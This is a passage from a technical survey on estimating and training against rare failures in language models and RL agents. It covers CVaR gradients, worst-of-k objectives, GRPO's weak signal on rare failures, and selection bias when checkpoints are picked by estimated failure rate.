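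This method makes the gradient noisier. In this example, one step in 512 draws all 10,240 samples and multiplies its correction by 512. Levy and colleagues prove that the average squared length of a correction is at most proportional to $1/(\alpha k)$ for a batch of $k$ samples. Dividing by $q_j$ cancels the improvement from larger batches, so every level can add about $1/(\alpha n_0)$ to the average squared gradient, and the total grows with the number of levels.

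In theory, this tradeoff is worthwhile. For convex losses, the number of samples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ is proportional to $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ in the bound for a learned threshold. Levy and colleagues also prove that no method that learns from random samples can do better than $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ in the worst case. At $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is on the order of 100 million samples, regardless of how the method handles bias.

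### Small batches in practice

In Levy and colleagues' 2020 experiments, plain batches did better than the multilevel estimator. Besides the ImageNet classifier described earlier, they trained one on 60,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, mixed with 600 typed ones. With $\alpha$ at 2%, plain batches of 500 came within 2% of the lowest CVaR after 115 passes through the digits, and batches of 50 after 189. Exact gradients took 1,035 passes.

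The multilevel estimator, with $n_0 = 10$, avoided the bias of small batches but converged much more slowly. For a related objective that also gives high losses more weight, it had not come within 2% of the best value after 30 passes through ImageNet, while plain batches of 50 reached that level in five passes.

Levy and colleagues conclude that the error from bias became negligible at batch sizes as small as 10. This fairly describes the ImageNet results, but on the digits, a classifier trained with batches of 10 performed on new images more like one trained on the average loss.

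The difference may be due to $\alpha n$, which was 1 for ImageNet and 0.2 for the digits with batches of 10. Training no longer depends on $\alpha$ once $\alpha n$ is 1 or less, so batches of 10 gave the same gradients on the digits for a target of 2% as they would have for 10%.

When $\alpha n$ is far below 1, the surrogate can give the worse model the better score. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.2 in 1% of rollouts and is otherwise harmless. Model B has a loss of 0.1 in 1% of rollouts and a loss of 1 in one rollout in a million.

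| Model | CVaR at $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ | Average largest loss in a batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.127 |
| B | 1 | 0.063 |

B is five times as bad as A by CVaR, but training on batches of 100 would favour B. Small batches succeeded on ImageNet because the surrogate and the true CVaR had nearly the same minimizer, which is not the case here.

Multilevel Monte Carlo could in principle correct this. With $n_0 = 100$ and $m = 17$, the target batch has 13 million rollouts, about 13 of which belong to the worst millionth, and the average step uses only 1,800. But only one step in 65,536 draws the full batch, and that step multiplies the correction by 65,536. A training run of 10,000 steps has an 86% chance of never drawing the full batch, so the estimate can be right on average but wrong in most runs, as with a poor importance sampling proposal.

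### Making the worst of k the objective

A developer can also adopt a finite-sample objective as the goal itself. The *worst-of-k* loss is the average of the largest loss among $k$ independent rollouts:

$$W_k = E\big[\max(L_1, \dots, L_k)\big].$$

Plug-in CVaR training with batches of $k$ optimizes this surrogate when $\alpha \le 1/k$. A larger batch changes the objective in plug-in training, but a developer who counts subsets can keep $k$ fixed and draw $N > k$ rollouts to reduce noise.

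Any $k$ of the $N$ rollouts give an unbiased estimate of $W_k$, namely their largest loss, so the average over all $\binom{N}{k}$ subsets is unbiased too. There is no need to list the subsets. The $j$-th smallest loss $L_{(j)}$ is the largest in a subset if the other $k-1$ members come from the $j-1$ losses below it, so

$$\widehat W_k = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{k}}\sum_{j=k}^{N}\binom{j-1}{k-1}L_{(j)}.$$

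For $N = 4$ and $k = 2$, there are six pairs. The smallest loss is never the larger of a pair, and the other three, in increasing order, are the larger in one, two and three pairs. If the losses are 0, 1, 3 and 8, the estimate is $(1 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 + 3 \times 8)/6 \approx 5.17$.

For binary failures, $W_k$ is the probability of at least one failure in $k$ uses. With $c$ failures among $N$ rollouts, the estimate becomes

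$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) used this formula for the opposite purpose, deriving unbiased gradients for the highest reward among $k$ attempts and for *pass@k*. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, and is a common measure of how well models write code. The paper's results carry over to worst-of-$k$ if we replace rewards with losses and minimize instead of maximizing.

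They also prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than $k$ samples. This follows because the expected value of any estimate from $N$ binary outcomes is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $N$, while $1-(1-p)^k$ has degree $k$. Estimating worst-of-a-million without bias therefore requires a million rollouts in at least some steps. Multilevel Monte Carlo is consistent with this limit because it sometimes draws the full target batch.

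### Assigning the blame within a group

The simplest gradient estimate for worst-of-$k$ multiplies the largest loss in each subset by the sum of $\nabla \ln P_\theta(y_i)$ over the subset's members, so harmless rollouts get blamed for a failure in the same subset. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls the best-of-$k$ version of this problem "hitchhiking", where poor answers get credit for appearing alongside a good one.

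The blame cancels on average but adds noise. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on rollout $i$ reduces the noise without adding bias. One option is the largest loss among the other rollouts in the subset, which leaves only the amount by which $i$ raises the subset's largest loss. Another is the average worst-of-$k$ loss over subsets that exclude $i$. The table gives the weight on each rollout's gradient for the four losses above, with $k = 2$.

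| Loss | No baseline | Subset without the rollout | Average over subsets that exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.83 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.17 | −1.17 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | −1.17 |

Training makes rollouts with positive weights rarer and those with negative weights more common. Without a baseline, the harmless rollout gets a positive weight half as large as the worst rollout's. In a one-dimensional test by Walder and Karkhanis, the baseline in the third column gave the lowest variance of the versions they compared.

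For binary losses, Zhang and colleagues show that the exact gradient gives each failure (a success, in their setting) a weight of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ and everything else a weight of zero. At $k = 100$, this weight is the slope calculated earlier for batches of 100, which almost vanishes at a failure rate of 5%. A developer whose model fails often could therefore start with a small $k$ and raise it as failures become rarer.

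### From the single worst to any rank

Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, extend subset counting to every rank. The $m$-th smallest of $N$ losses is the $j$-th smallest in a random subset of $k$ with probability

$$\binom{m-1}{j-1}\binom{N-m}{k-j}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

since the subset needs $j-1$ members from below it and $k-j$ from above. A developer chooses a weight for each rank, and OrderGrad gives an unbiased gradient for the weighted sum. It uses the baseline in the last column of the table, which requires $k < N$. The added computation is mostly sorting, and takes about a millisecond for a batch of 10,000.

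Averaging the worst $\alpha k$ losses in a batch of $k$ gives the plug-in estimate of CVaR. Its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected plug-in CVaR, but not of the gradient of the true CVaR. For exponential losses with mean 1 and $\alpha$ = 20%, the expected plug-in CVaR is 2.28 at $k = 5$ and 2.57 at $k = 50$, while the true CVaR is 2.61.

Parmas and colleagues measured the effect on gradients in a case where they could calculate the exact gradient. They drew $x$ from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, used $x^2$ as the loss, and estimated how the CVaR of the worst 20% changes with the mean. A larger $k$ made the estimates less biased but increased their variance. Raising $N$ at a fixed $k$ reduces the variance but leaves the bias unchanged.

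### Mostly tested on the best outcomes

Most language-model experiments with these estimators optimize for the best outcomes. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Walder and Karkhanis trained the 9B version of Google's Gemma 2 for the best of eight attempts instead of single attempts. Its chance of solving a problem within eight attempts rose from 37.1% to 42.6%, while its single-attempt score fell from 22.2% to 20.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested mathematical reasoning and got the best results when the number of attempts, $k$, was the same in training and evaluation.

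Parmas and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to maximize the average reward of the best two of four answers. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the trained model solved 81.0% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 71.9% after training with GRPO, a standard method for maximizing the average reward.

There is less evidence for the worst-case direction. The algebra is the same after a change of sign, but correct answers to these problems are common enough to appear in small groups, while most batches contain no rare failures.

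Parmas and colleagues included a worst-case term in one of their language-model experiments. They rewarded the best two of four answers for correctness and penalized the longest two for their length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped writing extremely long answers, and its single-attempt score was 40.3%, compared with 40.6% without the penalty. When they trained with GRPO and penalized the length of every answer, the score fell from 42.3% to 15.7%. This supports penalizing only the worst ranks, but every group of four has two longest answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures.

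In their clearest worst-case test, a simulated investor chooses between a high-yield asset that occasionally crashes and safer ones. Training on the worst 20% of outcomes, with $k = 128$ and $N = 256$, reduced the share of test runs that lost money from 35.3% to 0.5%, but it also lowered the average return from 14.6% to 10.7%. Crashes occurred in 10% of training episodes, so each batch contained about 26.

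When training language models, Parmas and colleagues also divide the weights in each group by the weights' standard deviation, which their proof of unbiasedness doesn't cover. This could matter for severe failures. If a group contains one failure and every other loss is zero, all the weights are proportional to the failure's loss, and the division cancels it, so a failure with a loss of 60 produces the same update as one with a loss of 1.

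They also form each group from answers to a single prompt, so the objective is the worst of $k$ outputs per prompt, averaged over prompts. This objective can differ between two models with the same average failure rate. If a model fails with probability $10^{-6}$ on every prompt, its worst-of-4 loss is about $4 \times 10^{-6}$. If it always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, its worst-of-4 loss is $10^{-6}$, the same as its average loss. Forming groups from rollouts on different random prompts would give both models a loss of about $4 \times 10^{-6}$.

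## Training when most batches contain no failure

A gradient estimator can be unbiased and still give no signal in nearly every batch, because most batches contain no failure. Language-model training usually draws a group of rollouts for each prompt and compares them. The table shows how often a group contains no failure if every prompt has the same failure risk. The last column covers a whole training step of 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each.

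| Failure rate | Group of 8 | Group of 64 | Step of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 99.2% | 93.8% | 36% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 99.9% | 99.4% | 90% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 99.9992% | 99.994% | 99.9% |

GRPO, the standard method mentioned earlier, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the rollout's *advantage*, which multiplies the gradient of its log-probability. If the reward is $-1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, all rewards in a group without failures are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the failure from that group.

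If one rollout in a group of 8 fails, the average reward is $-1/8$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt7/8$, or about 0.33. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the failure's advantage from $-0.875$ to $-\sqrt7 \approx -2.65$, and each harmless rollout gets $+0.38$. In a group of $N$ rollouts, a single failure gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{N-1}$, which is $-7.9$ for a group of 64.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training optimizes. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, the average update is 2.6 times the true gradient of the average reward for groups of 8, 7.8 times for groups of 64, and approaches 32 times as groups grow. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO optimizes an arcsine transformation of the average reward. This transformation is steepest where failures are very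 rare or very common.

The extra emphasis on rare failures doesn't make them easier to learn from. With groups of 8, the update is zero 99.2% of the time and about 125 times its average otherwise. Each nonzero update also lowers the probability of every token in the failed rollout, including hundreds of ordinary tokens that may have come before a destructive command. These unwanted changes average out only over many failures.

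A better baseline wouldn't help much. Zhou and colleagues prove that GRPO is asymptotically as good as a method that knows the model's true expected reward. In a group without failures, using the true average of $-0.001$ as the baseline would give each rollout an advantage of 0.001 before normalization, instead of zero. That advantage still contains no information about what the failure looks like.

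### Rare failures among common ones

A group can also produce an update because it contains a common failure, even when it contains no rare one. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often a group produces an update but contains no rare correct answer. The same sampling argument applies to rare failures.

Let $p$ be the total failure rate and $\tau$ the rate of the rare kind. GRPO gets a signal from pass/fail rewards only if some rollouts fail and others don't. The probability that a group of $N$ provides a signal but contains no rare failure is

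$$(1-\tau)^N - (1-p)^N - (p-\tau)^N.$$

The first term is the chance that a group contains no rare failure. The other two subtract the chance that every rollout is harmless and the chance that every rollout fails in a common way. Suppose 30% of an agent's rollouts fail, including 0.1% that delete a database.

| Group size | Signal, but no deletion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 16 | 98% |
| 64 | 94% |
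| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

The probability rises at first because larger groups are more likely to contain both failures and successes. It falls only when groups are large enough to contain deletions.

Such updates harm rare correct answers because they raise the probability of the correct answers in the group and lower that of correct answers outside it. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a model with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct answers.

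A rare failure that is missing from the group can become either rarer or more common. In a model with only three possible outputs (a good one, a common failure and a rare failure), an update that misses the rare failure moves probability from the common failure to the good output. The rare failure's probability also changes, but only because the probabilities must add up to 1. To first order, it falls if the good output is more likely than the common failure and rises if the good output is less likely.

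F-GRPO protects rare correct answers by multiplying every advantage in a group by $(1 - X/N)^\gamma$, where $X$ of the group's $N$ rollouts are correct. This shrinks updates from groups that mostly succeed. On Qwen2.5-7B with groups of 8, it raised the average share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. But the weight is counterproductive for learning from rare failures, because it shrinks their advantages too. When one rollout in eight fails and $\gamma = 1$, the weight is 1/8, so the failure's advantage shrinks from $-2.65$ to $-0.33$.

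### When the worst outcomes are all equally bad

CVaR training has a related problem even when failures are common. Its gradient weights each rollout in the tail by $L_i - \hat v$, the amount by which the rollout's loss exceeds the estimated VaR. If all the losses in the tail are equal, every weight is zero. This happens when a batch contains no failures, and also when equally bad failures fill the tail, as in the earlier example with binary losses.

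*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) studies this in a simulated maze. Each step subtracts 1 from the score, up to a total of 32, and reaching the target adds 16. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes (complete runs through the maze) and imposes a random penalty that averages 32. The penalty on this path averages 6.4 over all episodes but 76 over the worst 5%. A longer path avoids the guard, so it has the better CVaR at $\alpha$ = 5%, although the short path is better on average.

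During standard CVaR training, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the target. All of them had a loss of exactly 32, so the gradient vanished. More generally, suppose a fraction $\beta$ of episodes share the worst loss. The gradient stays at zero unless a batch of $N$ happens to contain fewer than $\alpha N$ such episodes. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of this happening in any of $n$ training steps is at most

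$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\alpha$ = 5%, $\beta$ = 25% and batches of 400, the chance of escape is below one in ten million even after a million steps. Larger batches make escape less likely because the share of tied episodes in each batch stays closer to $\beta$.

Greenberg and colleagues call the other problem *blindness to success*. The weights $L_i - \hat v$ are never negative, so training makes bad episodes rarer but never directly makes good ones more common. In some batches, the agent took the long path in up to half of its episodes. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so training discarded them and the agent never learned to prefer that path.

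### Oversampling hard conditions

The method of Greenberg and colleagues, CeSoR, combines two changes. The first is to start training with all the episodes and tighten $\alpha$ gradually. At step $m$ of $M$, the method uses

$$\alpha' = \max\left\{\alpha,\; 1 - (1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8M}\right\},$$

which reaches the target $\alpha$ after 80% of training. Early batches therefore include successful episodes, but training on all episodes also teaches the agent the risky short path.

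The second change counteracts this by making dangerous conditions more common. A sampler controls the probability that a guard is present and the average payment. After each batch, it uses the cross-entropy method to fit these settings to the conditions in the worst episodes. It draws 80% of the next batch with the new settings and 20% with the original ones, and importance weights correct for the change in sampling. Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5, which keeps them stable but brings back some bias.

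If the sampler could draw episodes directly from the worst fraction $\alpha$, the variance of the gradient would fall to at most $\alpha$ times its usual value. At $\alpha$ = 5%, that is at least a twentyfold reduction. A real sampler achieves less because it controls only some of the randomness.

In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when training combined the sampler with tightening $\alpha$. Tightening $\alpha$ alone led the agent to take the short path, and the sampler alone did no better than standard CVaR training.

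Greenberg and colleagues also tested a driving simulation with $\alpha$ = 1%, where the agent follows an erratic car that brakes hard in about 4% of drives. CeSoR kept a larger distance, which reduced CVaR by 28% compared with the baselines. Standard CVaR training did worse than training on the average, even when judged by CVaR. In a third test, agents allocated computer servers for requests that occasionally surged. Standard CVaR training kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more during surges.

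The sampler requires control over the environment's randomness. Developers of language models often have some control, since they choose the training prompts and can simulate a tool's responses. But like importance sampling over prompts, the sampler can't help when the model has the same small risk on every prompt. Like splitting, it also needs losses that rise as a failure approaches.

### Using the episodes outside the tail

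Three later methods need no control over the environment. They get more information from the episodes that CVaR training normally discards.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, note that an agent often needs to be cautious only in a few situations. They combine a policy $\pi^n$ trained for average performance with an adjustable policy $\pi'$:

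$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + (1-w(s))\,\pi^n(a \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action and $w(s)$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. All episodes help train $\pi^n$, while CVaR gradients train $\pi'$ and $w$. In a version of the guarded maze, the cautious route differs from the ordinary one only near the start, and the learned weight on $\pi'$ was high only there. The ordinary policy also reaches the target often enough that the worst losses are no longer all equal.

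Luo and colleagues also tested their method on a lunar landing game and on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. In some of the robot tests, it learned a cautious policy where standard CVaR training failed to learn a reasonable one. The method is less suitable when the cautious policy differs from the ordinary one in most situations.

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but treats all the good ones as equally good. In terms of losses, it replaces each loss $L$ with $\max(L, c)$, where $c$ is a cap, and minimizes the average. If $c$ is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, this has the same solution as minimizing CVaR.

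The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula gives a short proof. Since $\max(L,c) = c + (L-c)_+$, a policy that minimizes the average of $\max(L,c)$ for a fixed $c$ also minimizes $g(\theta, c) = c + E[(L_\theta-c)_+]/\alpha$. A policy's $g$ is never below its CVaR, and the two are equal for the best policy, so the minimum of $g$ is the best possible CVaR. Any policy that minimizes the capped loss therefore has the best possible CVaR.

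Good episodes now have a capped loss of $c$, which is below average, so training with a baseline makes them more common. The right value of $c$ is unknown, so the method moves it a little towards the latest batch's VaR after each step. This could fail in the maze, where setting $c$ to a VaR of 32 would raise every smaller loss to 32 and the gradient would vanish again. Mead and colleagues therefore keep $c$ slightly below the loss of an overly cautious policy, such as one that does nothing. Reaching the target then counts as an improvement from the beginning.

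Mead and colleagues test their method on several environments, including a betting game that starts with 16 tokens and lasts six rounds, with an 80% chance of winning each bet. Betting everything in every round gives 268 tokens on average but loses everything in 74% of games, so it has the worst possible CVaR at $\alpha$ = 20%. They report that their method achieves consistently better CVaR than the baselines in this game and the other environments, which include mazes and a car navigating roads with uncertain travel times.

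Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at every level between 0 and $\alpha$. Their objective is

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha + \omega\,E_{\beta \sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta\big].$$

The two terms are equal for any policy, so the weight $\omega$ doesn't change the goal, but training estimates their gradients differently. It estimates the first gradient from only the worst episodes. For the second, it uses a learned function that predicts the quantiles of the remaining loss from each situation, and every observed step in every episode helps train this function. Suppose two independent accidents each happen once in a thousand episodes, and a loss falls in the worst millionth only when both happen. If the first accident doesn't change what can happen later, the function can learn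 about this combination from episodes that contain only one accident.

Luo and Delage report that their method substantially improved on standard CVaR training and consistently beat the other methods they tested. They restrict it to policies that ignore the losses accumulated so far, which makes the policy easier to learn but can rule out the best one. The method's advantage would probably be smaller for language models, because a language model's state is the whole text so far, which rarely repeats exactly.

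| Method | Test environments | Needs control over randomness |
|---|---|---|
| CeSoR | Guarded maze, driving, server allocation | Yes |
| Mixture policies | Guarded maze, lunar landing, simulated robots | No |
| Return capping | Betting game, car navigation, guarded mazes | No |
| Quantile gradients | Tasks where cautious behaviour is easy to verify | No |

The three methods without a special sampler do not make failures appear in the data. For example, with return capping at $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the correct cap is a loss that only one rollout in a million exceeds. A batch of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of containing no such rollout, in which case all the capped losses are equal and the gradient is zero.

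### Tail objectives in language-model fine-tuning

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) applies CeSoR's gradual tightening to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to get high scores from a reward model. At each step, the model writes completions to a batch of prompts, and training keeps only those with the lowest rewards. The fraction kept falls from 100% to the target $\alpha$, which ranged from 20% to 40% in tests of different settings.

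This pools completions from different prompts, so the tail consists mostly of completions of hard prompts, such as the beginning of an angry film review. A rare bad answer to an ordinary prompt enters the tail only if the model produces it in that batch.

The algorithm also departs from the correct CVaR gradient because it applies a standard policy-gradient method to the selected completions without subtracting VaR from their rewards. Its baseline is instead a second network's prediction of those rewards. Because this network learns from the selected completions, it should tend to predict their average reward rather than VaR, the reward at the boundary of the tail, which would leave the gradient biased.

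The next table compares this method with ordinary RLHF on the hardest test prompts. The losses are the classifiers' scores, with the sign reversed where necessary so that lower is always better.

| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 1.16 | 0.44 |
| Positive film reviews, GPT-J | 1.51 | 1.11 |
| Non-toxic online comments, GPT-2 | −1.69 | −2.06 |
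| Non-toxic continuations, GPT-2 | −2.56 | −2.83 |

The GPT-2 results are averages over three training runs, and the GPT-J result comes from a single run. For film reviews, GPT-2's results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The reductions in toxicity are much larger than the variation between runs.

These figures measure the average loss on hard prompts, not the average over the worst outputs, so a model could do well on this measure and still occasionally write something terrible.

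Chaudhary and colleagues found that their method earned a higher average reward than ordinary RLHF, both over all prompts and on the hardest ones. However, *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of human-written text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 on film reviews. When they lowered $\alpha$ from 40% to 20%, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Part of the improvement could therefore come from optimizing the classifier's score more aggressively. A comparison with ordinary RLHF at the same perplexity would help separate this effect from that of the method itself.

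*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures CVaR for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so its objective does concern rare bad answers to the same prompt. It trains one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so the user can choose how cautious the model should be. A small network learns the threshold for each prompt and $\alpha$, as in the learned-threshold method described earlier.

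They trained with $\alpha$ between 10% and 90% and drew 32 responses per prompt, so about three responses belonged to the worst 10%. For evaluation they drew 64, and the average over the worst 20% used 13 of them. The table shows results for Pythia-70M, a small model with 70 million parameters. The two middle columns show Chaudhary and colleagues' method at a fixed $\alpha$, and the last shows the single adjustable model. Lower values are better, and the average over the worst 80% is close to the overall average.

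| Loss and evaluation | Trained at $\alpha$ = 10% | Trained at $\alpha$ = 90% | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, worst 20% | −8.48 | −5.57 | −8.54 |
| Harmfulness, worst 80% | −9.14 | −8.74 | −9.19 |
| Negative reviews, worst 20% | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Negative reviews, worst 80% | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity, worst 20% | 0.105 | 0.292 | 0.105 |
| Toxicity, worst 80% | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

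Training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% reduced toxicity in the tail by almost two thirds. It made the near-average result worse only for film reviews, where the loss rose from 0.11 to 0.21. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviations over five training runs were about 0.25.

Liu and colleagues also used their learned threshold to train a separate model for each $\alpha$. In most cases, these models did better than models trained by keeping the worst responses. But the smallest $\alpha$ was 10%, far above the values at which a learned threshold did worse in Levy and colleagues' experiments.

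The main training setup used 10,000 steps with 8 prompts each and 32 responses per prompt, or 2.56 million responses in total. A failure that occurs in one in a thousand responses would appear in about 23% of steps until training made it rarer. A one-in-a-million failure would appear two or three times in the whole run.

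## What happens when the estimate is used to choose or train a model

A training run produces many checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at different stages. A developer who estimates the failure rate of each one will usually release the one with the lowest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the lowest of them is too low on average, an effect called *selection bias*.

To prove it, let $m$ candidates have true failure rates $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and unbiased estimates $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_m$. In every test, the lowest estimate is at most the estimate for candidate $j$, whichever $j$ we fix in advance. Its expectation is therefore at most $E[\hat p_j] = p_j$. This holds for every candidate, including the safest one, so

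$$E\Big[\min_i \hat p_i\Big] \;\le\; \min_i\, p_i.$$

The chosen candidate's true failure rate is at least as high as the safest candidate's, so its estimate is also below its own true rate on average. The candidates don't have to be independent, so the result still holds if they all take the same test. The plug-in CVaR is too low for the same reason, except that the minimum is taken over thresholds instead of candidates.

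### Twenty checkpoints

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a failure rate of $10^{-3}$, and the developer runs 1,000 tests on each. A single checkpoint has a 37% chance of showing no failures. On average, about seven of the 20 show no failures, and the chance that at least one does is 99.99%. The developer picks one of these and reports that it had no failures in 1,000 tests. The report is accurate, but a developer who tested 20 checkpoints with this failure rate could almost always make it.

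The usual 95% upper bound for a test with no failures, here 0.3%, also no longer holds with 95% confidence. If every checkpoint had a failure rate of 0.3%, a single checkpoint would have a 5% chance of passing without a failure, but the chance that at least one would do so is 64%.

The next table shows how the bias shrinks with more tests. All 20 checkpoints still have a failure rate of $10^{-3}$.

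| Tests per checkpoint | Expected failures in each | Average lowest count | Reported rate too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4.6 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 82 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 941 | 6% |

Choosing the model with the lowest estimated failure rate can still be a good way to get a safer one. If ten checkpoints fail at a rate of $10^{-3}$ and ten at $10^{-4}$, a random choice among those with no failures in 1,000 tests gives one of the safer checkpoints about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice among all twenty. The reported failure rate of zero is still too low.

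### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. With three equally good options, the estimate for the chosen one is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. With 30 options, it is too high by about two standard errors, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post on the paper.

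The bias is smaller when one option is clearly better, but *The Optimizer's Curse* understated how much remains. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that if the true values of three options are one standard error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22. At three standard errors apart, it is 0.07. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) similarly finds that selection bias builds up while candidates are close and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead. When failures are rare, an option needs a very large number of tests to gain a clear lead.

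Public rankings of language models have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied the ranking of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. They estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' score of 79.2%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Reusing a test many times makes the bias larger. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on new ones when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposed changes were real improvements, so many of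 the apparent gains were luck. Later versions must also beat the inflated score, which may cause the loop to reject real improvements, but Hu and Tang could not isolate this effect.

Candidates that take the same test usually share some of their sampling error, and the shared part doesn't affect which one wins. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated model selection, measured a selection bias of 0.27 points, while a formula based on each model's own standard error gave an upper bound of 1.30 points.

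### Choosing by CVaR

When a developer chooses a model by its plug-in CVaR, selection adds to a bias that is already there. If $\theta$ stands for the candidate or the parameter setting,

$$E\Big[\min_\theta \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(\theta)\Big] \;\le\; \min_\theta E\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(\theta)\big] \;\le\; \min_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta).$$

Selection causes the gap on the left, and the plug-in estimator causes the gap on the right. The table shows both gaps for 20 equally good checkpoints with exponential losses and $\alpha$ = 1%, where the true CVaR is 5.61.

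| Rollouts per checkpoint | Average estimate for one checkpoint | Average lowest estimate of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.19 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.56 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.60 | 5.3 |

With 1,000 rollouts, selection raises the total bias from 0.05 to 0.8, because it turns the much larger random error of the estimates into bias.

*Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn, 2009) found both biases in simulated investing. The plug-in CVaR was slightly too low for random portfolios and much too low for portfolios chosen to minimize it. In one simulated market, all five assets had a 5% chance of crashing together each month. An investor with 50 months of data chose the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR over the worst 1% of months, for a fixed expected return. Over 50 simulations, the estimates for the chosen portfolios ranged from 11% to 50% of the money invested,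 while their true CVaRs ranged from 27% to 106%.

Minimizing variance instead gave true CVaRs of 27% to 30%. The variance estimate uses all 50 months, while the plug-in CVaR at this level depends only on the worst one. A less relevant measure can therefore lead to a better choice if its estimate is much less noisy. That advantage can disappear with more data. In a market where crashes had a power-law tail, investors with 400 months of data and no target return generally did better by minimizing CVaR.

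### Fixing failures and retesting

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and finds 12 failures, each of a different kind. The developer fixes all 12, reruns the same tests, and finds no failures. The retest shows that the repairs worked on those prompts, but it provides almost no evidence about the kinds of failure that the first run missed.

The *Good-Turing estimator* uses the first test to estimate how common those kinds are. If $s$ kinds of failure appeared exactly once in $n$ tests, the estimated probability that the next test produces a new kind of failure is $s/n$. Here that is 12 in 10,000, the same as the estimated failure rate before the repairs.

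To see why this works, set aside one test at a time and ask whether it contains a kind of failure that appears in none of the others. This is true of exactly $s$ of the $n$ tests. More formally, if kind $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and $U$ is the total probability of the kinds that did not appear, then

$$E\Big[\frac{s}{n}\Big] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n = E[U].$$

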